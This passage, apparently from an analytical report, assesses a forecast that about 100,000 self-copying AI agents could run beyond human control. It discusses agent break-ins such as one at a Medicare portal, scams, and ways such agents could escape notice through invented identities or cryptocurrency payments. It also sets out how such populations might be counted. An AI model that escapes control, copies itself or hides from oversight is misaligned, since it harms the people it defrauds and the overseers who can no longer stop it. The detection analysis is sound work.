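The last quantity in the formula also requires more than recognising an attack by an AI agent. For an event to support Ånestrand's forecast, somebody has to establish that the agent was copying itself and that no human could stop it. Investigators recognised many attacks by AI agents in 2026 and attributed them to criminals, states or AI companies. They could easily mistake a destructive agent running on a stolen account for a criminal's tool.

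All this concerns only 3% of the forecast population. The 70,000 agents that earn money would be harder to find. An agent that did good freelance work under an invented name would cause no incident for anyone to notice, and one that sent scam emails would be hard to pick out among the many humans who do the same.

### Few agents, or few recognised

The simplest explanation for how little has been recorded so far is that hardly any self-sustaining agents exist, and the experiments support it. Small models couldn't complete the sequence in October, and the only open model that completed it needed a large server and unsecured devices. A population on rented servers would need a steady income, and no experiment has shown that agents can earn one. Every large fleet that investigators have traced belonged to a company.

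The other explanation is that such agents exist and few people recognise them. OpenAI took weeks to discover its own agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, although it had the agent's records. An agent on a privately rented server may have no such records and no company to look through them. Volunteers found the fleet on Tencent's cloud and expect that there are "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". The counts from Palisade's decoy server and Moltbook would probably have missed such agents too.

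For a population of 100,000, the first explanation is much more likely. That many agents would probably need thousands of accounts with cloud companies, which keep records of who pays and how heavily each machine is used. In Ånestrand's scenario, a cloud company notices several accounts that pay for large amounts of computing in cryptocurrency and run programs that need unusual amounts of memory. The company or one of its employees then copies the model and sells access to it instead of telling the authorities. A real company might also keep quiet for a while, but it is hard to believe that all of them would. For a population of a few dozen or a few hundred agents, the record can't show which explanation is right.

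Two groups that searched separately could estimate the total number of self-sustaining agents better than either could alone. Suppose one group found 20 agents, the other found 10, and five were on both lists. The second group would have found a quarter of the first group's agents, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all agents. Its 10 agents would then imply a total of about 40. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would be too low if both groups found mainly careless agents, and the method can't produce an estimate if neither group finds any.
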